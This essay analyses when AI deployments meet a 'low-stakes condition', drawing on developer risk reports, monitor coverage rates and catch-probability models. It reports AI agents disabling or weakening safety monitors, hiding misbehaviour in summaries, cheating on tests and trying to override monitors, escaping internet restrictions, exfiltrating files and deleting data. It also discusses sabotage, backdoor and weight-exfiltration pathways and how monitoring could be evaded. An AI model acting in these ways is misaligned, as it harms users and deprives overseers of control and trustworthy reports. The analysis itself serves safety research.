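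The same delay matters more for a system that makes more decisions. The billion decisions that Raj reported for Anthropic's research and engineering agents in August 2026 come to about 32 million a day. Suppose a system of that size has a fault in all its agents that causes one bad action per million decisions, the rate stays constant, and bad actions from separate runs add up towards the same harm. The delays below come from different systems and companies, so this is an illustration, not an estimate for Anthropic.

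| Delay | Taken from | Decisions made | Bad actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 minutes | Containment of the access key | 2 million | 2 |
| 5 days | GPT-4o, from first release to full rollback | 160 million | 160 |
| 55 days | Medicare, from intrusion to discovery | 1.8 billion | 1,800 |
| 11 months | Anthropic's missing filters | 11 billion | 11,000 |

If the critical number Z were 50, the developer would have about 37 hours to detect the fault, contain it and change the behaviour. The GPT-4o rollback, the fastest complete correction in the record, took more than three times as long. Ninety minutes would be fast enough, but the contractors had access for about two weeks in all, during which the imagined system would take about 450 bad actions.

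These figures assume that every bad action contributes to the harm. If only one in a hundred did, the developer would have about 155 days to respond, and only the eleven-month delay in this table would be too long. Whether failures are corrected in time depends far more on what the bad actions have in common than on whether a company responds in three days or five.

### Rolling back instead of retraining

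Christiano's guarantee relies on online training, but OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, about one every ten weeks. When something goes wrong between updates, developers mostly restore an older version, add a filter, restrict access or pause.

OpenAI responded to the Medicare intrusion with measures that restrict what a model can do but don't teach it to stop looking for a way in. It blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned and gave models stored copies of web pages instead. It also expanded its monitoring and paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models, IT-Online reports. Separately, it held back a version of its Astra model that had failed safety evaluations, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website*.

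Pausing a model or rolling it back can still limit the damage from one failure better than retraining can. A paused model makes no decisions, and a developer can restore an old version before it has found a fix. OpenAI was still testing new fixes for GPT-4o when it announced the rollback in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Failures need not become rarer if the AI does not learn from them. Suppose a new fault appears every ten million decisions, and the developer corrects each one after it has caused 100,000 bad decisions. Then 1% of decisions are bad, however long the deployment lasts. If the system makes a hundred times as many decisions, the total loss grows a hundredfold, but Christiano's limit grows only tenfold, because it scales with the square root of the number of decisions.

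More frequent training might not have prevented these failures. The GPT-4o update was partly an attempt to learn from use, and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This change and others had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. Training the model on those ratings every hour would probably have made it flattering sooner.

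The Medicare intrusion happened during training and evaluation, when correcting a model should be easiest. But if a score depends only on whether the model finds the right figure, a successful break-in can raise the score, no matter how small k is.

### Does the behaviour go away?

Developers can sometimes remove a behaviour by removing its cause. Claude had formed cartels in a vending-machine simulation, which Anthropic blamed on business training. Anthropic left that training out of Claude Opus 4.8, and the new model no longer formed cartels. But because the fix came with a new model, it could not correct the old one while that model was in use.

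Blocking one route is less reliable. OpenAI wiped its agents' message board in July, but the agents built another within days. NDTV Profit links OpenAI's later pause in training and tool use to an agent that got past its restrictions on internet access.

Similar behaviour has appeared in more than one OpenAI model. On 9 July 2026 the company discovered that models in training for its GPT-5.6 series had put instructions in their summaries to hide mistakes or misbehaviour. On 9 August it discovered that an unreleased research model had inserted unrelated instructions into 27 summaries. These cases suggest that correcting one model would not have been enough. However, the dates are when OpenAI discovered the problems, so they don't show that it had fixed the first before the second occurred.

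OpenAI may have discovered one unauthorised file upload too late to help prevent another. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI model that could not find a source for its answer uploaded a file to a hosting service and tried to cite it. In April 2026 a group of agents had trouble sharing local files, and one of them uploaded the files to the public internet. Financial Express gives 25 May 2026 as the discovery date for what appears to be the October case. If it is the same case, OpenAI discovered the first upload after the second had happened.

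A test may wrongly suggest that a behaviour has stopped. In an experiment that thezvi describes, Anthropic trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue high scores by cheating. On coding tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, it cheated more than the version without this training. When Anthropic presented the same tasks as a test for cheating, the trained version cheated significantly less, often reasoning that it was expected not to cheat. The untrained version's rate hardly changed.

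A model that Anthropic had trained to cheat often tried to hide its cheating or override the monitor when told that somebody would check for it. An obvious test could therefore make a failed fix look successful. Because the model had been trained to cheat, the result does not show how common such behaviour is.

### Failures that nobody has found

A table like the one above can include only failures that somebody found, which makes the delays look shorter than they are. Suppose developers find half of all failures within a week and the other half after a year. Someone who studied only failures that began in the past six months would see just the quick half and conclude that detection takes a week at most, although the true average would be about six months.

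Publicity can bias the record in the other direction, because a problem that a developer fixes within an hour rarely becomes news. Companies also choose much of what the public learns. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after outsiders reported them, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI warns that its six reports are not a complete account and don't show how often such failures happen. The dates can therefore show that delays of several months occur, but not how common they are.

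A risk assessment has the same weakness. Anthropic's assessment of February 2026 did not account for the bioweapon filters that had been off since the previous May. In August the company raised the February rating from very low to low.

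## How do developers argue that a few bad actions will not suffice?

Anthropic's ratings are based on a long public argument about how its own models could contribute to a catastrophe and why they probably won't. The company first made the argument in a pilot report in October 2025 and has revised it several times since. The February 2026 report comes close to addressing the low-stakes condition directly. In it, Anthropic argues that Claude Opus 4.6 would have to complete a series of subtle, difficult steps to cause a catastrophe through "a small number of acute acts of sabotage", and that somebody would probably catch it first.

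This claim is weaker than the condition itself. Anthropic allows that a few actions might be enough to cause a catastrophe if a model carried them out well, but argues that Opus 4.6 could not carry them out well enough. Its conclusion depends on the model's weaknesses as well as the environment, so Anthropic has to argue it again for each more capable model.

### Eight pathways

The February report describes eight pathways to catastrophe. For each, Anthropic estimates how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single action would be (complexity). It also grades how much protection comes from the model's apparent lack of inclination to misbehave in this way, and how much from monitoring and similar safeguards.

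| Pathway | Frequency | Complexity | Lack of inclination | Monitoring and safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Code backdoors for later models to use | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Copying model weights out and running them elsewhere | Low | High | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning later models' training data | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Moderate |
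| Lasting rogue deployment inside Anthropic | Moderate | High | Moderate | Weak |
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | High | Low | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | High | Moderate | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Varied | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |

Anthropic gives no numbers for these levels, so "low" might mean one action or twenty, and readers cannot derive a critical number Z from the table. Anthropic treats lack of inclination as strong protection against both high-frequency pathways, because frequent misbehaviour needs a consistent aim, but as only moderate protection against the three pathways that need few actions.

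For those three, Anthropic relies more on the difficulty of sabotage. It says that it tries not to depend heavily on any one experiment, so a saboteur would have to find the rare result that matters and falsify it without anyone noticing. A backdoor would have to be easy for a later model to find, hard for people to find, and much more useful than the weaknesses already in the code. These are good reasons to expect sabotage to be difficult, but they depend on how the staff work. If the company rushed a release based on one experiment, sabotaging that experiment would be much easier.

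No pathway in the table combines low frequency with low complexity. Such a pathway would be the clearest violation of the low-stakes condition, and Anthropic says it needs more specific monitoring where a pathway requires neither high frequency nor high complexity. It is hard to establish that no such pathway exists. For example, Anthropic doesn't think an isolated lapse would be enough to poison a later model, because that takes more data than a model can produce in one session. But it makes an exception for a model that also inserts malicious instructions into a widely used internal tool. One edit could then make many instances produce the bad data.

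The rogue deployment has the weakest protection of the eight. Anthropic acknowledges that even one successful launch could have serious consequences, though the model would then have to keep operating undetected.

The outcomes Anthropic chose are intermediate events that are not catastrophes themselves but could make a later one possible. Several would begin with enabling actions. It makes sense to count actions only up to these events, for the same reason as in Shlegeris's datacentre story.

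### Why repeated attempts help

Anthropic's August 2026 report gives a four-step argument about reversible threats, where people can still undo the damage if they find it in time. The argument covers use inside the company but not diffuse sandbagging, and it assumes that the misalignment is either already known or appears only in particular contexts.

1. A model causing this kind of harm would probably make several attempts.
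2. Many of those attempts would fall where Anthropic monitors its models.
3. Monitoring would probably catch at least one.
4. Anthropic would then probably prevent or repair the harm.

If monitoring catches each attempt with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one in n attempts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a monitor's chance of catching each attempt, q, is 0.3, its chance of catching at least one is 30 percent after one attempt, 66 percent after three and 97 percent after ten. A monitor that misses most attempts can therefore be very useful if the model makes many of them. In February, Anthropic argued that catching even a low percentage of attempts at targeted sabotage would probably be enough, because staff would then search for the rest.

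As with repeated debates over a paper, repeated sabotage is much less likely to be caught if the monitor misses each attempt for the same reason. If the monitor recognises only three methods of sabotage out of ten, and a model picks one at random and uses it ten times, the chance of catching it is still only 30 percent.

A developer may also not act after a single catch. Anthropic wrote in February that "just a handful" of unambiguous detected attempts could lead it to remove a model from important work, modify it heavily or monitor it more closely. With q at 0.3, ten attempts would trigger a response 62 percent of the time if three catches were needed, but only 15 percent of the time if five were needed.

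thezvi doubts that a catch would stand out. Anthropic already detects and tolerates lesser kinds of misalignment, so reviewers might not recognise a dangerous attempt as something different. Suppose an agent edits a file outside its permitted folder. It may be starting a plot, or it may be overeager to finish its task. If reviewers assume the second and move on, the monitor has caught the attempt but the harm continues.

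A model also may not misbehave persistently. thezvi points out that the trigger for misbehaviour could be the model's confidence that nobody is testing it, or a chance to gain a lot. A model that waits for such an opportunity may try only once. In its separate report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic considers a model that decides it can't risk discovery, so it does nothing or acts only in ways that will go unnoticed for many months. Anthropic thinks a current model is very unlikely to arrive at this strategy without earlier failures that gave people warning. That seems plausible if abilities improve gradually, but it also requires people to notice and understand the earlier failures.

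### What the monitors cover

The second step depends on which activity Anthropic monitors. In February, its automated monitor for Claude Code, the company's coding tool, covered at least 10 percent of prompts by most employees. According to rud.is, Anthropic had two monitors by August, and their coverage varied greatly. The last column below gives the number of attempts needed for a 95 percent chance that the monitor reads at least one, assuming that each attempt is a single item and the monitor samples at random.

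| Internal traffic | Share monitored | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | All | 1 |
| Important tool calls by common coding agents | 25% | 11 |
| Other output with written reasoning and tool use | 5% | 59 |
| Other internal traffic with tool use | 0.2% | About 1,500 |
| Everything else | 0.02% | About 15,000 |

A monitor can read an attempt without recognising it, so a real monitor would need more attempts than this. But Anthropic doesn't rely on these monitors alone. Employees watch agents as they work and report odd behaviour, and people review code before it enters shared codebases. A second stage of automated checks removes false alarms and sends about 50 cases a week to researchers.

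According to rud.is, the cyber incidents behind the August rating change all happened on traffic that Anthropic sampled at 0.2 percent. This presumably refers to Anthropic's own tests, since AISI ran its exercise itself. Claude broke into real systems in six of Anthropic's runs. If the monitor had sampled whole runs at that rate, it would have had about a 1.2 percent chance of reading at least one of the six. Sampling individual steps would give a higher chance of reading at least one step, because each run contains many, but a single step of an attack can look normal in a hacking exercise.

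In this case six attempts went uncaught, which thezvi cites as a reason to doubt that the company would notice something worse. But Anthropic's argument concerns catastrophic harm, and a plot that large would probably leave more traces than a few basic break-ins.

An agent may also not be monitored at all. In the incident where an agent deleted many computing jobs, old instructions had caused the main agent to start helpers with permission checks switched off. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked this, but its automated monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of the sensitive clusters.

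Anthropic also acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, and describes them only in the unredacted report. The formula above assumes that q stays the same from one attempt to the next. If the first undetected attempt disables the monitoring, the chance of detection stays at 30 percent no matter how many attempts follow.

In February Anthropic also thought that most pathways would take at least a few days to become irreversible. It expected that if dangerous information spread to hundreds of instances during that time, a human operator would probably come across some of it. The attack on Hugging Face shows that hundreds of agents can share a plan for days without a developer stopping them. It does not refute Anthropic's claim, because Anthropic had limited that claim to deployments with safeguards like its own.

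### When the first success is final

Repeated attempts offer less comfort if the damage is permanent, because a catch has to come before the first success. Suppose each attempt succeeds unnoticed with probability s, leads to a catch that ends the campaign with probability c, and otherwise changes nothing. If the model keeps trying, the chance that it succeeds before anyone catches it is

s/(s + c).

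| Chance of success per attempt, s | Chance of a catch per attempt, c | Chance that success comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 3% |
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 83% |

In this model one successful attempt is enough, so Z is 1 if each attempt counts as one action. The deployment can still be fairly safe in the top row because the AI usually fails and people usually find out. Anthropic similarly expected that if Opus 4.6 tried to copy its weights out, it would fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. A more capable AI would raise s and, if it hid its attempts better, lower c.

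The August report names copying out the weights and running a lasting rogue deployment as the likely routes to irreversible harm. Anthropic argues that it would probably stop either before catastrophe followed. It protects the weights with physical and administrative barriers and monitoring. For example, it limits how much data can leave its systems and requires two people to approve access to the weights. In February it also argued that an escaped model would struggle to pay for computing power and keep itself running. It suggested that catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk by more than a successful escape would increase it.

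thezvi finds this part unconvincing. He thinks that a rogue deployment as Anthropic defines it would have to do so much that staff would probably notice, but sees no reason to assume that an escape by Model 2, Anthropic's most capable internal model in the August report, would do little harm. Anthropic's own description of its security gives some support to that worry. It covers criminals, activists and corporate spies, but excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers. An AI agent at work inside the company has more in common with an insider than with a criminal outside it. As its skill approaches that of a sophisticated insider, the stated protection no longer clearly applies.

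Anthropic's reasoning about escape therefore gives only modest assurance about models it has not studied. METR's finding that agents could not make a rogue deployment highly robust supports that reasoning for the models of early 2026.

### If a model can hide what it does

Most of the August argument relies on the claim that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods people use to evaluate and control them. A model will probably reveal a plot if it has to reason in writing, makes visible mistakes and can't judge when someone is watching, but it may hide one if it can plan without writing anything down and choose its moments well.

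The claim affects nearly everything else. Anthropic divides most of the risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment across many situations, and unknown misalignment in particular contexts. For each, it treats the risk as a product:

probability of occurrence × harm if it occurs × share of harm not prevented.

Suppose the probability is 1 percent and safeguards prevent 90 percent of the harm. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001 of the possible harm. If the model is good at hiding, both figures may be wrong at once. If the probability is 10 percent and safeguards prevent only 10 percent of the harm, the expected loss is 0.09 of the possible harm, which is 90 times as large. According to thezvi, Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

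Its evidence comes from tests of whether models can reason without showing it, conceal their actions and misbehave selectively. thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert abilities might recognise these tests and hide its skill. Anthropic had partly answered this concern in February. It had trained Opus 4.6 to do well on tasks like those in its coding and mathematics tests, so the model would be unlikely to fail them deliberately. Anthropic found deliberate failure harder to rule out on tests of sabotage itself, but still considered it unlikely.

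The argument also gives little reassurance about honest mistakes, which both the April update and the August report leave out. A model that misunderstands an instruction and deletes something important has no reason to plan in secret or make several attempts, so the damage may be the first sign of trouble.

Google DeepMind relies even more heavily on inability in its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the stealth to cause severe harm by scheming. Unlike an argument based on counting attempts, this one covers a single action as well as a hundred, but it stops working when the model gains the missing skill. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Once a developer can't show that a model is unable to do something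 dangerous, it has to rely on safeguards, and the number of chances they will have to stop the model matters again.

### What METR examined

In its review of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) separates the safeguards specific to each pathway from four general claims that Anthropic applies to every pathway. Three of these claims concern whether the model has dangerous aims and could hide them from the assessment. The fourth is that Opus 4.6 has limited ability to reason in secret and to carry out complex long-term plans.

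The evidence for the fourth claim is thin, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) shows in discussing another part of the February report. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Even if the 16 were a random sample, this result would be consistent with about one in six employees disagreeing. All 16 could also be wrong about a model they had only recently begun to use.

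More specifically, employees said in the survey that the model struggled to manage week-long tasks with ordinary ambiguity and to keep track of large codebases. Those weaknesses would hinder a long plot more than a short one. Anthropic itself said its case against the model having reached the higher level of autonomy was more tenuous than for any earlier model.

According to rud.is, a METR staff member also spent three weeks in February and March trying to defeat Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic had fixed by August. This test is more direct evidence about q than a general argument that people would notice. The April update on Claude Mythos Preview at first made such testing sound more extensive than it was. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that the testers had attacked one key component of the monitoring system,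 not the full system.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's risk ratings for its models stayed almost the same for ten months. In October 2025, it rated the risk that Claude Opus 4's misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible. It gave Opus 4.6 the same rating in February. In June, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "low" in the summary of a system card, the document that accompanies a new model, then corrected the rating to "very low" on 25 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeats the "very low" rating for Fable 5.

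Three weeks later Anthropic raised its rating to low. The Next Web reports that the company cited uncertainty after the recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. People inside the company disagreed about the change. Anthropic kept the higher rating in the system card for its next models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, again citing uncertainty.

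Raising the rating without withdrawing a claim is odd but defensible. If a developer's argument implies that serious surprises are unlikely and several then occur, the developer should trust the argument less, even before it knows which step was wrong. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of AISI's exercise when it published the August report, and it had concluded from the missing bioweapon filters that "other, similar issues unknown to us" had become more likely.

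thezvi makes a related objection to the eight pathways. Anthropic chose the list and then explained how it would deal with each item, so success on the list says little about a danger that nobody thought to include. An outside reviewer could look for such dangers. In April Anthropic (2026) gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews of its risk reports. The trust did not request one for August.

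Anthropic asked an instance of Mythos 5 to review a draft, with access to internal documents and messages. The review, which took 24 minutes, called the section candid and largely faithful but criticised part of it as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed one of the most informative incidents from the public version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published without addressing them in more detail. A model's review of a case about its own trustworthiness is weak evidence that the case is sound, but an outside reviewer could start by checking its objections.

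## Which present uses come closest to the condition?

Anthropic's reports rate a model, but the low-stakes condition also depends on what people give the model access to. Ordinary text chat probably comes closest to meeting it, while military uses and agents inside AI companies are probably furthest from it. The evidence for this ranking is fairly good for coding agents, limited for finance and almost absent for the military.

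### What agents do with their permissions

The best usage data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their products. It had Claude read each call in context and judge how risky it was, how independently the agent was working and whether a person was involved.

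By Claude's count, 80 percent of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73 percent of the calls. Only 0.8 percent of the actions appeared irreversible.

The 73 percent is an upper limit. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that they sometimes included a person where there was none, but were nearly always right when they listed nobody as involved. People were also less involved in harder work, with some part in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on highly complex ones.

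In Claude Code, newer users let the agent work without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This works well for file edits, which the user can reverse, but an interruption may come too late to prevent a deletion.

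User approval may not be much of a check either. Users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The rate would be high if most requests were harmless, but the company says people also stop paying close attention.

Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* describes an experiment that gives another reason for doubt. Fifty analysts used versions of Claude Code that had been instructed to favour one of two reasonable options at each of four decisions. The analysts didn't know about the instructions, and they chose the favoured option 86 percent of the time, compared with the roughly 50 percent expected if the agent had no influence. This suggests that a person working with an agent is often not an independent judge of its choices, though it doesn't show that the analysts would have approved something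 disastrous, since both options were reasonable.

### Why 0.8 percent can be a lot

In a sample of this size, 0.8 percent is about 8,000 irreversible calls. If nobody was involved in 27 percent of them, as in the whole sample, about 2,200 happened without a person. Anthropic does not report the actual figure, which would be lower if people watch irreversible actions more closely. Raj reported roughly a billion decisions a month for Anthropic's own research and engineering agents. At a billion calls a month, 0.8 percent would be eight million.

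Most irreversible actions do little damage. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. Suppose all 8,000 calls are mistaken emails that cost $5 each, for a total of $40,000. If one of them is instead the deletion of a database worth $5 million, the total loss rises to about $5.04 million and the stake bound ρ rises from $5 to $5 million, but the irreversible share is still 0.8 percent. Having agents draft half of the emails instead of sending them would then halve the irreversible share but leave ρ at $5 million.

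A sample can easily miss the action that determines ρ. If one call in a million is catastrophic, a sample of 998,481 has about a 37 percent chance of containing no catastrophic calls. Even if it contained one, the classifier would have to recognise it from context, and Claude could not see what the customer's other systems did next.

Anthropic also grouped similar calls and gave each group an average risk score from 1 to 10. Calls that planted hidden code to steal access keys scored 6.0, and calls that moved containers of metallic sodium around a laboratory scored 4.8. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored only 2.2, although one mistaken transfer might empty an account. Many of the riskiest calls were probably security tests, and Anthropic cannot tell whether the trades were real. To protect privacy, it left out groups with too few calls or customers, so if a single power company had let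 Claude operate its switches, that use would not have appeared.

### Evidence from other sources

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, studied tools instead of calls. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools that let agents read data, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something rose from 27 percent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. A download doesn't show that an agent used the tool, and the count excludes companies' private tools.

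Most of these tools support work with moderate stakes, such as administering computer systems. In riskier occupations they tend to do the safer parts of the job. For example, medical tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions. Finance is the main exception. The number of public servers offering payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, and Stein found a trend towards cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse.

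The study from another developer that most resembles Anthropic's covers Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Researchers examined hundreds of millions of interactions from July to October 2025 and found mostly mundane tasks, such as editing documents and searching for products, according to The Indian Express' *AI agents can do your tasks*. About 55 percent of the tasks were personal. The article gives no figure for how many were irreversible. It also describes an Australian who asked an agent to help him move up a gym class's waiting list. The agent exploited flaws in the gym's software and removed the person ahead of him.

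Incident databases record harm but not how many actions went well, so nobody can calculate a rate of harm from them. Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that METR had collected 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. Entries can also be wrong about whether damage was permanent. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss, although Railway recovered the data.

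Surveys by security companies suggest that many organisations would struggle to find out what an agent had done. In one survey of more than 380 professionals, only 12.5 percent could consistently trace an agent's full path, and 17.5 percent could automatically stop an agent that misbehaved (ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*). Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports a survey of 1,100 decision-makers, in which 49 percent could audit every action and roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a live system with nobody checking. These companies have a reason to publish alarming numbers, because they sell security products. But 70 percent of the second group said AI now takes actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier, so Anthropic's figures from last winter may already be too reassuring.

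The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that safeguards lower failure rates but remain insufficient for many high-stakes uses, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. It also concluded that agents for now complement people rather than replace them, as the law-firm blog Inside Privacy notes. If so, someone who could notice a mistake is usually still nearby.

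### Five kinds of use

Each use in the table is judged by the harm it could do to society, so losing one company's records does not count as a catastrophe. Entries marked "data" are supported by a measurement or a documented incident, and those marked "judgement" rest on reasoning or a comparison with other technology.

| Use | Worst effect of one action | Can people undo it? | How soon would anyone notice? | How many instances could fail together? |
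|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat, text only | Usually small, because a person has to act on the answer (judgement) | Usually, because the user can check before acting (judgement) | Within days if users can see the fault, as with GPT-4o's flattery (data) | Hundreds of millions of conversations, because users share a model (data) |
| Coding agents with access to live systems | One company's data, as at PocketOS, or more if other companies install the code (data) | Mostly, because few tool calls appear irreversible (data) | Quickly for an outage (data), but perhaps after months for records that nobody reads (judgement) | Every customer's agents, because one update can reach them all (judgement) |
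| Agents inside AI companies | Loss of oversight, because agents can reach the monitoring (judgement, though agents have weakened monitors) | Yes while staff can stop the agents, but perhaps not once model weights have left (judgement) | After nine days in the attack on Hugging Face (data) | About 700 in that attack, because they shared a service (data) |
| Agents in finance and infrastructure | Hundreds of millions of dollars or a wide outage, because one change can reach many systems (judgement, from failures of ordinary software) | Often for a bank payment, rarely for cryptocurrency (judgement) | Within minutes, because losses and outages are visible (judgement) | Many firms' agents, because firms may depend on the same few models (judgement) |
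| Military and government use | Deaths or a wider war, because the AI may help choose targets or interpret warnings (judgement) | Not for deaths, but often for an administrative decision (judgement) | At once for an air strike, but perhaps never for a slanted secret briefing (judgement) | Fewer instances, but several agencies may use one model (judgement) |

Text chat does best on the first two questions, apart from the rare conversation with a leader in a crisis, and worst on the last. Suppose an update raises the chance of a fatal mistake by one in ten million for each of 500 million users. No single answer matters much, but the expected toll is 50 deaths, many of which could occur before the developer withdrew the update.

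A chatbot also stops being text-only as soon as it can act. Mint reports that Meta's agent Muse accepted a $600 offer for a reviewer's keyboard and sent the buyer his pickup address. The reviewer had set one permission to "Always" but expected the agent to ask him about offers. Even if he canceled the sale, the buyer would still know his address.

Coding agents can meet the condition for society but fail it for the company whose data they work with. Anthropic's internal log of agents that took more initiative than their users intended includes one that tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic says its automated approval system should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

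Agents inside AI companies also do ordinary coding, but some of the code they edit monitors them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two agents had weakened its monitoring during routine work (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*). OpenAI had also seen several cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off (The Korea Times, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, 2026). OpenAI did not rate the two incidents among its most severe, but they show that an enabling action can happen by accident, since the agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission. Human intervention has also declined at Anthropic, where the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025.

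Ordinary software caused the large financial losses in the table, and nobody has yet recorded a comparable loss caused by an AI agent. Stein describes how a bank run could start if many agents withdrew money at once, but says structural risks like this are still mostly theoretical. Finance's ranking could therefore change quickly if payment agents become common.

The military row's ranking is entirely a judgement, because there seem to be no public usage figures to compare with Anthropic's. It ranks low only because of severity. Even with few instances, one decision could lose a large part of everything at stake. Much government work is far safer than military use, and an agent that sorts planning applications belongs closer to the coding agents.

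### One permission too many

The categories are broad, and a single permission can change whether a deployment satisfies the condition. Suppose a small company keeps its customer records in a database on Railway and uses a coding agent to maintain it. Losing a day's records would cost $20,000, while losing all of them would cost $5 million and close the business. The owners regard any loss above $1 million as catastrophic.

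Railway makes daily backups of the volume, the storage that holds the company's database. Every night the company also exports the whole database to a different provider, in a file called a dump. The dump matters because wiping a volume also deletes all its backups, according to Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*. The example ignores Railway's own disaster copies because the company does not control them.

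The table adds one permission at a time and assumes that somebody notices the damage within a day.

| The agent may also | Copies that survive the worst it can do | Largest lasting loss |
|---|---|---|
| Change records in the live database | Volume backups and dumps | $20,000 |
| Delete the volume | Dumps | $20,000 |
| Add new dumps | Earlier dumps | $20,000 |
| Delete old dumps | None | $5 million |

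Permission to delete the old dumps makes the deployment fail the condition. It raises the largest loss 250-fold, although the model and its error rate stay the same. The company can recover from deletion of the volume as long as the dumps survive, even though permission to delete the volume looks more dangerous.

An agent that could delete the dumps but not touch the database would also be fairly safe, because the company could make a new dump the next day. To cause a catastrophe, the agent must delete both, so the critical number Z is two if each deletion counts as an action, or one if the agent writes a script that does both. At a company that keeps no dumps, permission to delete the volume is enough, unless somebody can cancel the deletion in time.

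Giving the agent a token with narrower access may not help. The token that the agent found at PocketOS opened the whole account. Abdelwahab explains that Railway also offers tokens limited to one project, but a customer, 0xsikipon, reports in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that a project token can still delete volumes. Such a token protects the company's other projects but does not separate the data from its backups. The customer was complaining that the same token cannot rename a volume, so renaming one requires a more powerful token. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) puts least privilege, the rule that an agent should have only the access its task needs, first among its principles for managing agents. On Railway, even the smallest available token may include the power to delete.

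The permission that makes a catastrophic action possible can also look harmless. In Railway's guide, a small backup service makes the dumps, and its settings contain the keys to the storage that holds them. The guide suggests letting the same service delete old dumps to save space, so those keys allow deletion as well as writing. An agent with permission to read the service's settings could therefore delete every dump, even though the company never gave it permission to delete anything there.

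An agent that can change records but not delete them can still do catastrophic damage if nobody notices in time. Railway keeps daily backups for six days, weekly ones for a month and monthly ones for three months. Suppose the agent gradually corrupts a tax field that the company's accountant checks once a year. By then, every volume backup may contain the corrupted field, and if the company keeps only a few weeks of dumps, it may have no correct copy left.

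## Can a deployment be designed to meet the condition?

The owners of that small company could protect themselves against the corrupted tax field by storing one dump from each year where the agent cannot reach it. They would not have to change the model or lower its error rate. Choices like this partly determine how much damage one action can do. After the PocketOS deletion, Abdelwahab described Railway's approach as making destructive actions slow and recovery fast, and keeping the point of no return far from any single click.

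### What each measure changes

Engineers used most of these measures long before anyone deployed an AI agent.

| Measure | Effect on the condition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Backups the agent cannot reach | Lowers ρ for a deletion to the value of the work since the last backup | Stolen data, and errors older than the oldest backup |
| Waiting period before an action takes effect | Lowers ρ if somebody cancels the action in time | Actions that nobody notices |
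| Limit on total spending or on actions per hour | Caps the damage possible before correction, ρk | Harm that the limit does not count |
| Separate approval for irreversible steps | Raises Z, because a second party must also make a mistake | An approver who stops reading |
| Staged release of a new version | Lowers k, because fewer copies run before people see a fault | Faults that appear only in later stages |
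| Resets between runs | Stops bad actions in separate runs from adding up to Z | Anything that has already left the system |

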